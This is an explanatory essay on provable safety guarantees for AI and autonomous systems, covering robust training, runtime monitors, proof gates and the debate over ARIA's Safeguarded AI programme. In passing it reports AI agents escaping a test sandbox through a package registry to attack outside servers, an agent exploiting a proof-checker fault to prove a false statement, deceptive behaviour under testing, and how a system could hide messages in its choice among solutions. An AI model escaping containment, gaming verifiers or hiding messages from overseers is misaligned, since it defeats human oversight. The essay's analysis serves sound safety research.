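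Xu and colleagues had earlier built Wasserstein and KL sets around the whole preference dataset. They trained models on preferences that mostly rewarded fear in a text, then tested them on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. Ordinary DPO became much worse as the preferences changed, while both robust versions stayed stable. But when Jian and Yang tested the Wasserstein version on two small models, it beat ordinary DPO under every shift on one model and did worse on nine of ten measures on the other.

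Much of the gain in mathematics that Xu and colleagues report for KL-robust training may reflect a poor result from ordinary DPO. Their model, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 3% on a mathematics test with ordinary DPO and as much as 24% with KL-robust training. When Jian and Yang fine-tuned the same base model with ordinary DPO, it scored 19.5% on the same leaderboard's mathematics test, and their own method added at most 1.4 points. The comparison is not exact, because the two teams used different training data and settings. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, robust training also lowered the score on a test of multistep reasoning from 44% to between 34% and 36%.

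Xu and colleagues also prove that their robust parameters approach the best possible ones as the amount of data grows, but only for a simplified class of models and if the data covers the possibilities well enough. Their upper bound on the error shrinks as n^(−1/4) for n examples, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. They leave open whether a better analysis could close this gap.

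In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović give more weight to the highest-loss examples in each training batch, within a fixed limit. They trained on one preference dataset and tested on two others, which is a more realistic test than replacing words with synonyms. Accuracy improved on average, most clearly on reasoning tasks.

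Robust training can also make a model more capable. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them, and updates the groups as the model improves. Giving more weight to the hard groups raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by about 10% relative to the baseline. The problems are grouped by difficulty, so the gain is little evidence of how the model would behave in unfamiliar conditions.

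### What an average leaves out

Robust training limits only the average loss under the worst distribution in the set, so it can still allow occasional crashes. The proof for the braking code rules these out as long as its assumptions hold.

The same problem arises at a larger scale with language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that even very rare harmful outputs will occur when people query models billions of times a day. If one answer in a million is harmful, a billion queries produce about a thousand harmful answers. An average can also hide how severe the harm is. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that when a few outcomes are far worse than the rest, researchers should measure those outcomes instead of the mean.

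Some methods constrain more than a model's average harm. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes training a model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm. Many small improvements then cannot make up for additional disasters. But if the reference model causes a disaster once in 10,000 answers, the constraint allows the new model to do so just as often.

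Robust training can be useful where the proof does not apply. The vehicle's developers could include wet floors in the ambiguity set, with braking rates down to 2.5 m/s². The driving network might then learn to slow down earlier, which would make crashes on wet floors rarer. But the proof would still assume braking at 5 m/s². To extend it to wet floors, the developers would need to prove the braking code safe at the lower rate. At 10 m/s, the code would have to start braking 21 m from an obstacle instead of 11 m. The developers could make this change without retraining the network.

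### Which shifts to prepare for

The ambiguity set is a restricted scope, because the developers decide which changes to include and the guarantee covers only those. Defenders of robust training accept this but reply that real shifts are often mild and partly foreseeable, such as changes in lighting, worn floors and new kinds of parcels from customers. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend preparing for a limited class of plausible threats, perhaps a hundred realistic scenarios, because preparing for every possible context would take too much computation.

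This argument works well for conditions that developers can sample. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label some. Once a condition is in the data, it becomes a known group, and Sagawa and colleagues show that robust training can help with a group of only 56 examples. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may catch some of the conditions that are not in the data.

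It is harder to judge in advance which shifts are mild, because a change that an engineer might consider routine can be severe for a network. In Dong and colleagues' motor experiments, the domains were four operating conditions that an engineer would expect. When one of these conditions was missing from the training data, a network trained in the ordinary way diagnosed only 42% of cases correctly, and the best specialized method reached 51%. A network trained on that condition got 99.8% right, so the diagnosis was easy with the right data.

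## What the combined guarantee covers

A proof, a monitor for the operating domain and a fallback together support a conditional claim:

No violation occurs if the specification describes the harm correctly, the world model holds inside the domain, the system detects every departure from the domain in time, and the fallback then works.

While the delivery vehicle stays inside its domain, the proof rules out a safety violation. If the vehicle leaves, the monitor detects this and the fallback takes over. A supervisor with a stop button can act as an extra monitor. The proof doesn't rely on robust training, because that makes failures rarer without ruling any out.

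### The premises

The vehicle's specification forbids reaching an obstacle while moving. If the vehicle brakes so sharply that its load slides off and injures someone, it still meets the specification. A proof can't reveal this omission, because a verifier checks the system only against the specification it is given.

The world model can be wrong even after careful testing. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assumptions about the environment are often the most difficult and fault-prone part of engineering a system. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They got out through a package registry, a service for downloading software. OpenAI had tested the environment on the assumption that the registry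 only fetched packages, but the agents could also make it send other requests. A valid proof based on the same assumption would not have prevented the escape.

Detection has to come early enough for the vehicle to respond safely. Suppose the vehicle drives onto a wet floor at 10 m/s with an obstacle 15 m ahead. A moisture sensor at the wheels responds immediately, but the vehicle needs 21 m to stop on the wet floor. The sensor would have to detect water further ahead, or the vehicle would have to slow down before reaching places that might be wet.

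The fallback has to work outside the domain, where the original proof does not apply. It also has to work from whatever speed and position the vehicle has when the fallback takes over.

The claim also depends on the proof being valid. Lean is a language for writing computer-checked proofs, and its kernel is the program that checks them. Kang and Kim report that Lean's developers fixed several faults in the kernel in 2026, including one that an OpenAI agent had used to prove a false statement. The logical theory behind the proof must also be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Consistency is enough to ensure that a proved safety property is true. If the property were false, some particular run would violate it, and the theory could prove that violation too, so the theory would be inconsistent.

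### A bound on residual risk

Adding up the ways the claim can fail gives a bound on the residual risk. For one trip, let m be the probability that the specification, the proof or the world model is wrong, d the probability that the vehicle leaves its domain, u the probability that the monitor misses a departure, and f the probability that the fallback fails after a detected departure. Then

P(violation) ≤ m + d[u + (1 − u)f].

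Every violation requires at least one of these failures, so the probability of a violation is at most the sum of their probabilities. The bound does not assume independent failures, but u and f must be the rates for real departures from the domain.

Suppose that the vehicle leaves its domain on 1 trip in 1,000, the monitor misses 5% of departures, and the fallback fails in 1% of detected cases. Even with m set to zero, the bound is

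0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0000595,

or about 6 trips in 100,000. A fleet that makes 20,000 trips a day would have about 1.2 of these exposed trips daily. Most would probably end without a crash, because there has to be something to hit.

| Change | Exposed trips per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| Fallback never fails | 5.0 |
| Monitor misses half as many departures | 3.5 |
| Vehicle leaves its domain half as often | 3.0 |

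A better proof would not lower any of these figures, since they already assume a perfect one.

Bloomfield and Rushby mention a possible target for self-driving cars of one death per billion miles, about a tenth of the US rate, though they expect the public to demand much greater safety. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 40 million hours. If each delivery takes six minutes, the vehicle has an exposed trip about every 1,700 hours. The vehicle would meet the target only if no more than about one in 24,000 exposed trips caused a death.

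The term m has to be interpreted differently because a wrong braking rate affects the whole fleet, while a missed puddle affects only one trip. If engineers are 99% sure of the braking rate, m is 1% and the bound rises about 170-fold. That 1% is the chance that every vehicle has the same fault, not the share of trips that will go wrong, so making more trips does not average it out.

Testing can reduce this doubt, and it is more informative when there is already good reason to trust the design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are justifiably 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, n hours without a failure support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours, instead of n. A company could therefore test for 10,000 hours, operate a small fleet for 100,000 hours, and use that experience to justify a larger fleet. But tests on dry floors would not reveal a fault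 that appears only on wet floors.

### How one wet floor defeats every layer

On the wet floor from the first example, the vehicle can brake at only 2.5 m/s², but the proof, the shield and the emergency stop all assume 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the shield commands braking 11 m from the obstacle, exactly as its designers intended. The vehicle travels 1 m before the brakes act and has 10 m left. It reaches the obstacle at

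√(10² − 2 × 2.5 × 10) ≈ 7 m/s,

with half its original kinetic energy. A supervisor who presses the stop button at this point achieves nothing, because the brakes are already fully on. No component has malfunctioned.

Driving more slowly does not solve the problem, because the shield then brakes closer to the obstacle. At 7 m/s it brakes 5.6 m away, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s. Halving the braking rate means the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 71% of its speed before braking, whatever that speed was. A fallback for wet floors therefore has to change the braking rate in the shield's formula as well as the vehicle's speed.

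This also affects the residual-risk estimate. Suppose engineers measured the fallback's 1% failure rate on dry floors, but half of all departures involve wet floors, where the fallback always fails. The number of exposed trips then rises from 6 to about 53 in 100,000.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers gives their joint failure rate only if the layers fail independently. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 cases, multiplication gives one joint failure in 100 million. But if one case in 100,000 makes both fail, joint failures are at least 1,000 times as common as multiplication predicts. Bloomfield and Rushby call the multiplication "naive" because no practical test can show that failures are independent, and some situations are hard for every system. They give the example of a pedestrian in San Francisco whom a human driver's car threw under the wheels of a self-driving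 car. Training data for any perception system is unlikely to include such an event.

Extra layers can still be useful. Nuclear power plants have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system. The safety guarantee depends only on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

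### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a more conservative model, in which the proof and the shield both assume braking at 2.5 m/s². The vehicle would then have to slow to about 7 m/s where it can see only 11 m ahead. The new model would still be wrong on ice or spilled oil.

Independent sensing helps only if it checks the assumption that might fail. A second distance sensor protects against a dirty lens but not against a wrong braking rate. To check the braking rate, the vehicle needs a moisture sensor or a brief brake test on an empty stretch of floor, though the test takes time and might miss a puddle further on.

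More sensors can also mean more false alarms. Consider a vehicle that stops when either of two monitors raises an alarm. If each monitor misses 5% of departures, the combined miss rate is 0.25% if their failures are independent, but 5% if both miss the same departures. Either way, the vehicle stops for the false alarms of both monitors. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a system can manage two different world models without false alarms. Merging the models can introduce new errors, as it did in the Uber crash in Arizona.

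A separate team could also build a monitor from a different model. If the monitor is simple enough, engineers may be able to argue that it probably has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a monitor "possibly perfect". It allows a stronger claim than a monitor known only to fail rarely, because a faultless monitor cannot fail together with the main system. If the main system fails once in 10,000 cases and there is a 1% chance that the monitor has any fault, the combined failure rate is at most about one in a million. This bound assumes that doubts about the monitor are unrelated to the main system's failure rate. "Faultless" means only that the monitor meets its own specification, which may assume the wrong braking rate.

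The monitor's code needs checking too. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the compiled code does what the Copilot program specifies. Engineers still have to show that the program specifies the right checks.

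### From the model to the deployed system

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method for checking whether a running machine still behaves as the model in its proof allows. The proof establishes that every state the model can reach from a permitted starting state is safe. ModelPlex derives a monitor from the model, and the monitor compares the measured states before and after each step. If the model allows the change, the proof covers the new state. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that cannot measure everything directly, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies it to a set of safety rules for self-driving cars.

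On the wet floor, such a monitor would quickly detect a mismatch with the model. After a tenth of a second of braking, the model predicts a speed of 9.5 m/s, but the vehicle is still moving at 9.75 m/s. By then the vehicle has 9 m left and needs 19 m to stop. The monitor correctly reports that the proof no longer applies, but too late to prevent the crash.

Rounding can also make the software differ from the model. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) found that none of the verifiers they tested was sound for deployed networks, whose results can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. They expect a sound verifier to need strong assumptions about the hardware and software, for example that the same operations always run in the same order.

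A proof about a model therefore carries over to a deployed system under these conditions:

- The specification covers the harm, and terms such as "obstacle" refer to the right things in the world.
- The verifier accepts only valid proofs.
- The deployed program matches the one in the proof, including its weights, and the proof accounts for its arithmetic.
- The system starts in a state that the proof allows.
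- The real system and its surroundings do nothing that the model rules out.
- Sensor errors stay within the limits that the proof allows.
- Nobody has changed the software, the equipment or the way people use the system since the proof, or engineers have confirmed that the proof still holds.

Engineers can check some of these conditions by experiment. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) recommends testing whether the conditions assumed in proving a property still hold in practice, rather than retesting the property.

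### Updates and self-modification

The last condition is difficult to meet for a system that keeps learning or rewrites its own code. Gumbau Mezquita asks whether an algorithm could predict if a program will stay safe after an update. Suppose an update rule turns each program into a new version whose behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour. Then whether the update leaves a program's safety status unchanged is also a property of the old version's behaviour. If some programs have this property and others lack it, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide the question for every program.

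For example, suppose a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update deletes every answer except the one to input 0. The update makes a program that answers every input unsafe, while a program that never answers stays unsafe. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the update changes its safety status.

A safety certificate can remain valid while a system's behaviour changes, if the updates provably preserve safety. For example, if the proof covers a vehicle's braking code whatever the driving network does, developers can retrain the network as often as they like without affecting the proof. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from a theorem that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, but this does not follow. An update that replaces every program with the same unsafe one satisfies the theorem's conditions, yet its effect on a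 program known to be safe is easy to predict. Rice's theorem does imply that no procedure can correctly judge the safety of every possible update, since an update could install any program.

Checking an update also takes time, and a new version that starts running before the verifier finishes is unchecked until then. If the check took two minutes, the vehicle's controller would make 1,200 unchecked decisions, and the vehicle could travel 1.2 km at full speed. Developers can avoid this by keeping the old version in control until the new one passes, but the delay can be dangerous if the update fixes a serious fault. A system that overwrites itself without keeping a working copy would have to stop until the check finished.

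Some of Gumbau Mezquita's other results depend on worst-case constructions. One theorem concerns verifiers that approve a system if it passes tests on a finite set of inputs. For any such verifier, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of updates that behave well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. The construction requires knowing the test inputs in advance, does not work against a verifier that analyses the code, and does not show how often ordinary updates cause harm. The undecidability result is also about the worst case, because it concerns a method that must work for every program. The unchecked interval, however, needs no special construction, because it occurs whenever a system starts running before its check is complete.

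### Classifier gates and proof gates

Many updates are small changes to a network's parameters, as in fine-tuning. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Arsenios Scrivens compares two kinds of gate for deciding which changes to accept. A classifier gate learns from examples of safe and unsafe changes, while a proof gate accepts a change only if a proof shows the result is safe.

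Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens wants the sum of all the δₙ to be finite, so that the total risk stays bounded, and the sum of all the TPRₙ to be infinite, so that improvement never ends. For a classifier, the two rates are linked by

TPRₙ ≤ C δₙ^β,

where C and β depend on how much safe and unsafe changes overlap, and β is less than 1. If β is 2/3 and δₙ falls as 1/n³, for example, TPRₙ is at most C/n². Over infinitely many steps this adds up to only about 1.64C, so the gate eventually rejects almost everything. Scrivens proves that the same happens whenever δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, provided the overlap meets a mathematical condition. Some slower schedules escape this result.

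The limit also matters over finite periods. Suppose safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the false-acceptance rates may total at most 1 over a million steps. Even the best possible classifier's acceptance rates for safe changes then total only about 87. The total for a proof gate that accepts half of the safe changes would be 500,000.

Scrivens's proof gate starts from a controller that keeps a distance of at least m from every obstacle. If changing the parameters by a distance x moves the controller's path by at most Lx, every change smaller than

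r = m/L

is safe. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tried this on a simulated robot with 240 parameters. With m = 0.326 and L = 44.57, the safe radius was about 0.0073. Checking a change took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for a full simulation. The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, and all were safe. All 18 classifiers that Scrivens tested failed to meet the two conditions.

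The comparison is unfair to the classifiers, however, because most of them had to judge much larger changes. The proof gate accepted no changes of that size. At the smaller size used for the proof gate, a gate that approved everything would also have made no mistakes.

The theorem also assumes that wherever safe changes occur, unsafe ones can occur too. This cannot be true of the full set of parameters, because every change within the radius r is safe. A classifier that measured the size of the change could apply the proof gate's rule and never accept an unsafe change. The assumption can hold when a classifier receives only a summary of the parameters that mixes safe and unsafe changes. The theorem therefore limits gates that rely on such summaries, but not every gate that learns from data.

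A proof gate's exact guarantee and a classifier's statistical guarantee both apply only to a restricted domain. The exact guarantee can be narrow, and in the robot experiment it covered a list of 100 pairs of start and target positions. But the statistical guarantee can extend to new cases that resemble the classifier's training data.

Scrivens also tested the proof gate on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, of which 147,456 could change. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. This tests competence, so a model could pass while giving dangerous advice. All 50 changes sampled inside the chosen radius passed, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. Scrivens estimates that the gate would accept 35% of safe changes.

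The GPT-2 result is not a proof, because Scrivens estimated L from samples and multiplied the estimate by a safety factor of five. The formula m/L would have given a radius of about 97, but a separate cap reduced it to 2.53. For a network of GPT-2's size, Scrivens's analytical bounds give a radius of only 0.00018 per layer, enough for three or four steps of fine-tuning.

To allow larger improvements, the gate can check the new version thoroughly and then draw a new safe region around it. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm improved over ten rounds while avoiding obstacles. The arm's safety margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 in a typical run. In one of five runs, the gate accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. Scrivens also fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a 7.6-billion-parameter language model. With a safety test of 10 prompts, the gate let no detected violations through. With 50 prompts, 20 of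 the 49 thorough checks failed and the final model did not pass the test, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee of no false acceptances.

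## The dispute over general-purpose AI

Researchers have so far verified only narrow systems, such as a braking controller, a collision-avoidance network and a gate on an agent's tools. Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply the same method to far more general AI, including systems more capable than people. Their critics mostly accept that proof works in closed, well-understood domains, but doubt that much of what people want or fear from general-purpose AI falls within such domains.

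### The case for extension

Dalrymple and colleagues call a system guaranteed safe if a verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets a specification, relative to a world model. The specification should reflect the risks that society has agreed to accept, and the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. The guarantee can be a proof that no violation will occur, an upper limit on the probability of one, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the computation continues.

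They argue that testing alone can't support strong claims about advanced AI, because attackers search for the inputs that testers missed and a deceptive system may behave well only while being tested. They compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

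As with a shield, the AI model itself can remain opaque, as long as whatever it produces passes the verifier. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, calls this arrangement a gatekeeper. The document is the founding thesis of a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. For balancing an electricity grid, a gatekeeper would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as a maximum probability of a blackout. People audit both.
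2. Developers adapt a powerful model into a controller for this one task, in a form that is easy to verify.
3. An AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a small, trusted program checks the proof.
4. The controller runs only if the proof passes. A monitor compares the grid with the model and hands over to a backup if they disagree.

Each gatekeeper covers one application. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, expects generality to come from repeating the process in many applications.

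### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. In one analysis of Mars missions, software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure, so perfect software would have left the other 80%.

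Biology is even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and approves a sequence only if the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit. Dickson argues that this would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

A simulation also needs data about its starting point. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain in the same detail would produce a million times as much.

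Ammann replies that a safety proof does not need exact predictions, only a model that allows everything the real system can do, even if it also allows things that never happen. The delivery vehicle's developers build such a model when they assume weak brakes, so the proof covers more floors but the vehicle must drive more slowly.

For viruses, Ammann suggests modelling how each protein that a virus encodes interacts with each protein on the surface of a human cell. If none of the virus's proteins could help it enter the cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that it is beyond current capabilities.

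This is a good answer to the claim that only a whole-body simulation would do. But it covers only one route to harm, and DNA can also do damage in other ways, such as when somebody inserts it into cells with gene-editing tools. A machine that refuses a fixed list of known pathogens is much easier to verify because it needs little biology, but it gives no protection against anything else.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This does not follow, because an attacker has to predict only one route to harm, while a verifier has to rule out every such route.

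Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. A person using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the computer that runs it. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Dickson expects that physical inspections would still be necessary and that AI companies would resist them.

### People in the world model

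Many applications need a model of human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of people can be both accurate and understandable, so they propose listing a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check them all. This works for the delivery vehicle if the model lets people walk in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s, because human movement has physical limits.

There is no similar limit on how people respond to what they read. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the guaranteed safe AI paper was drafted, does not believe anyone can build models conservative enough to be sound and still useful. Another critic, who broadly agrees, asked what such a model of human psychology would look like. If the model includes every reaction people might have to a message, almost any message could lead to harm, and the gatekeeper must block nearly all of them. If it excludes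 some reactions, somebody has to show that no reader will ever have them.

Writing the specification is just as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Developers could use a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might reduce complaints by persuading users that nothing was wrong.

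Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots well. The most dangerous systems would not talk to people and would only submit solutions to formally stated problems. Even then, a system could hide a message in its choice of solution. If 1,024 grid schedules are equally acceptable, each choice can carry 10 bits, and a hundred schedules can carry 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The system can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This requirement makes the proof harder, and a weaker version would only limit how much information the choice can carry.

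Excluding conversation from the operating domain deals with manipulation without anyone having to define it, but it also rules out much of what people use AI for. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of AI in general when arguing that it is necessary. Ammann's best reply is that narrow applications can still reduce general dangers. For example, provably secure software in a power station would protect the station from attacks by an unverified AI system.

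Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a real guarantee would make runtime monitoring unnecessary. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on a world model and the monitor is there to detect when that model is wrong.

### Cars on an open road

A separate exchange was about how far such guarantees extend for self-driving cars. A defender of the approach cited Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical rules for keeping a safe distance, giving way and driving cautiously where the view is blocked. For instance, a car must always be able to react and brake without coming within 50 cm of a pedestrian, given certain assumptions about how the pedestrian moves.

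The defender originally claimed that if everyone followed the rules, these cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. Critics replied that the road might be slippery, the software might misread the road's layout, or a pedestrian might run out. The defender then narrowed the claim to accidents the cars caused, and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out and for events such as lightning strikes.

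Changing the verb makes the claim much weaker. Suppose the delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s when a person steps out 5 m in front of it. The vehicle brakes as designed but still hits the person at about 7.7 m/s. Its developers may be able to prove that it was not to blame, but the person is still injured. The defender replies that no driver can prevent every such collision, and that a car that had to do so could hardly drive at all.

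One critic predicted that any gate around a driving AI would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. The defender thought most of the rules reduce to simple checks on speed and distance. This is probably true once the car knows what is around it, but the checks can't be more reliable than the perception system that supplies their inputs.

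Dietterich objected that safety in an open world cannot be proved. For example, new kinds of personal transport keep appearing, and their riders move in ways that no existing model describes. A proof would require a self-driving car to recognize every situation its model leaves out, which Dietterich considers impossible to guarantee. He also stressed that someone has to maintain safety after deployment, even as budgets shrink and experienced staff leave.

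The defender agreed about open worlds in general but maintained that the narrower problem of not causing accidents was still manageable. Dietterich suggested calling such results provable safety given stated assumptions, and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce those assumptions. The defender adopted the wording. On this description, the two sides disagree more about how far the assumptions can be reduced than about what a proof establishes.

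### Adding up narrow guarantees

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* challenges Ammann's plan to cover many applications one at a time. It accepts that developers can achieve narrow objectives under restricted conditions, but argues that alignment "does not compose", so systems that are safe separately may cause harm together or through their effects on society.

One of its examples is predictive policing. If the police send more officers to an area, they record more crime there, and software trained on these records sends still more officers. This can happen even if the records are accurate wherever the police patrol. In another, a small group of hackers encounters an unfamiliar computer system. An AI model explains how the system is built, interprets its logs and adapts some code. Each answer may be permissible, but together they could enable an attack that the group would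 otherwise have abandoned.

The San Francisco power cut is a similar case. A driverless taxi that stops at a junction where the traffic lights are out avoids a collision, but hundreds of stopped taxis can block a city's streets.

Proofs about the parts of a system can sometimes be combined into a proof about the whole. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend dividing a large proof into obligations for each component, with explicit conditions on how the components interact. If every delivery vehicle provably stays within its own stretch of corridor and the stretches never overlap, no two vehicles can collide. This works because the engineers know all the vehicles and can state how they might interfere with each other. For a similar proof in the hacking example, the gatekeeper would need information about what the group intended and what it had learned from other sources.

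The paper also responds directly to guaranteed safe AI, saying that a sufficiently accurate world model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Outsiders can challenge explicit assumptions, which is an advantage over an opaque model, but making the assumptions explicit does not make them true.

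### Competing with unrestricted AI

Companies may not adopt a gatekeeper even if it works. A company that skips the modelling and the proofs can release its product sooner, and a single general-purpose model can do many jobs that would each need a separate gatekeeper.

Dalrymple answers that assurance opens markets closed to unproved systems. Unreliable AI is good enough for entertainment, media, advertising and sales, but not for running a power grid or a medical supply chain, where a verified system mainly has to outperform existing operations. Dalrymple and colleagues add that much of the work is done only once. After researchers have written a good specification and built the tools, checking the next system should take less work, whereas developers have to repeat a full set of tests for every new model.

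Dalrymple also models the choice facing rival developers or governments as a game. Each decides whether to commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. The outcome depends on how long the necessary research takes and what share of unrestricted AI's economic value the restricted systems provide in the meantime:

| | Years of research | Share of unrestricted AI's value | Result |
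|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3% | Nobody wants an agreement |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | Cooperating is best for each player if the others cooperate |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 20% | Cooperating is best for each player if the others cooperate |

These figures are assumed for illustration, not measured. Even in the favourable cases, a player who doubts that the others will cooperate has a reason not to cooperate either. The argument about markets is more convincing, but only where customers insist on proof. If customers accept a good test record instead, an unproved system can enter the same market. A verified controller in a power station also does not stop anyone from using unrestricted AI elsewhere.

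### ARIA's change of course

The aim in the first thesis was to demonstrate a gatekeeper in an application worth billions of pounds, and so build a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees was feasible. ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning components. By April 2025 it was also funding nine research teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

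In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million award shortly before the application deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each leading model of the previous year had exceeded expectations. Many of the abilities the award was meant to fund now seemed likely to arrive soon without it.

ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy grids, though existing projects continued. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the plan to offer a much safer alternative to general-purpose chat models assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and progress had been too fast for that assumption to hold. The assumption mattered because a gatekeeper offers little protection against a model that anyone can use without one.

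Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis, in May 2026, after taking over from Dalrymple as programme director. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. The £18 million went to open-source tools that help people and AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and physical systems remain a later goal.

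This change supports the competitive objection, at least on timing, because unrestricted AI spread before the restricted alternative was ready. It also moves the programme towards the kind of closed domain that critics consider suitable. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, argues that attacks made purely by sending data to a computer are a bounded problem. If engineers can specify everything a program may do and prove that it does nothing else, such an attack has nothing to exploit. The argument does not cover deceived employees, misconfigured systems or physical leaks of information. ARIA estimates that purely digital attacks account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

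ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code used on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals describes eight-week cycles, in which a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the last week goes to reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

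### What cheaper proofs change

The new plan depends on AI greatly reducing the work needed to produce proofs. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models received 12,504 formal specifications and had to write programs and prove that they met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean.

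Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but thought that major help with modelling and specification would come only with superintelligence, if at all. The benchmark supports the first prediction but does not test the second, because every task started with a finished specification. Ammann expects AI to help with specifications too, by finding hidden assumptions and surprising cases for people to review. But as proofs become easier to produce, trust in a system depends more on its specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. If a specification for a firewall omits a type of connection, attackers can still get through even if an AI system proves the firewall correct in minutes. ARIA therefore pays for the independent attacks even though the software comes with a proof.

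## Restricted scope in regulation and certification

Regulators already tie approval to a stated scope. Manufacturers submit tests, analysis and records as evidence that a system is safe enough within that scope, and usually don't have to provide a mathematical proof. The table compares four sets of rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rules | Who sets the scope | Who checks | What happens at the edge | Who answers for going outside it |
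|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for driverless vehicles | Manufacturer | Approval authority | The vehicle stops in the safest possible place | Mainly the manufacturer, since the vehicle must detect the edge itself |
| EU proposals for machine learning in aviation | Applicant | Aviation authority | People override the system and recover | Still open for advanced automation |
| US plans for updating medical AI | Manufacturer | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The update needs a new application | Manufacturer |
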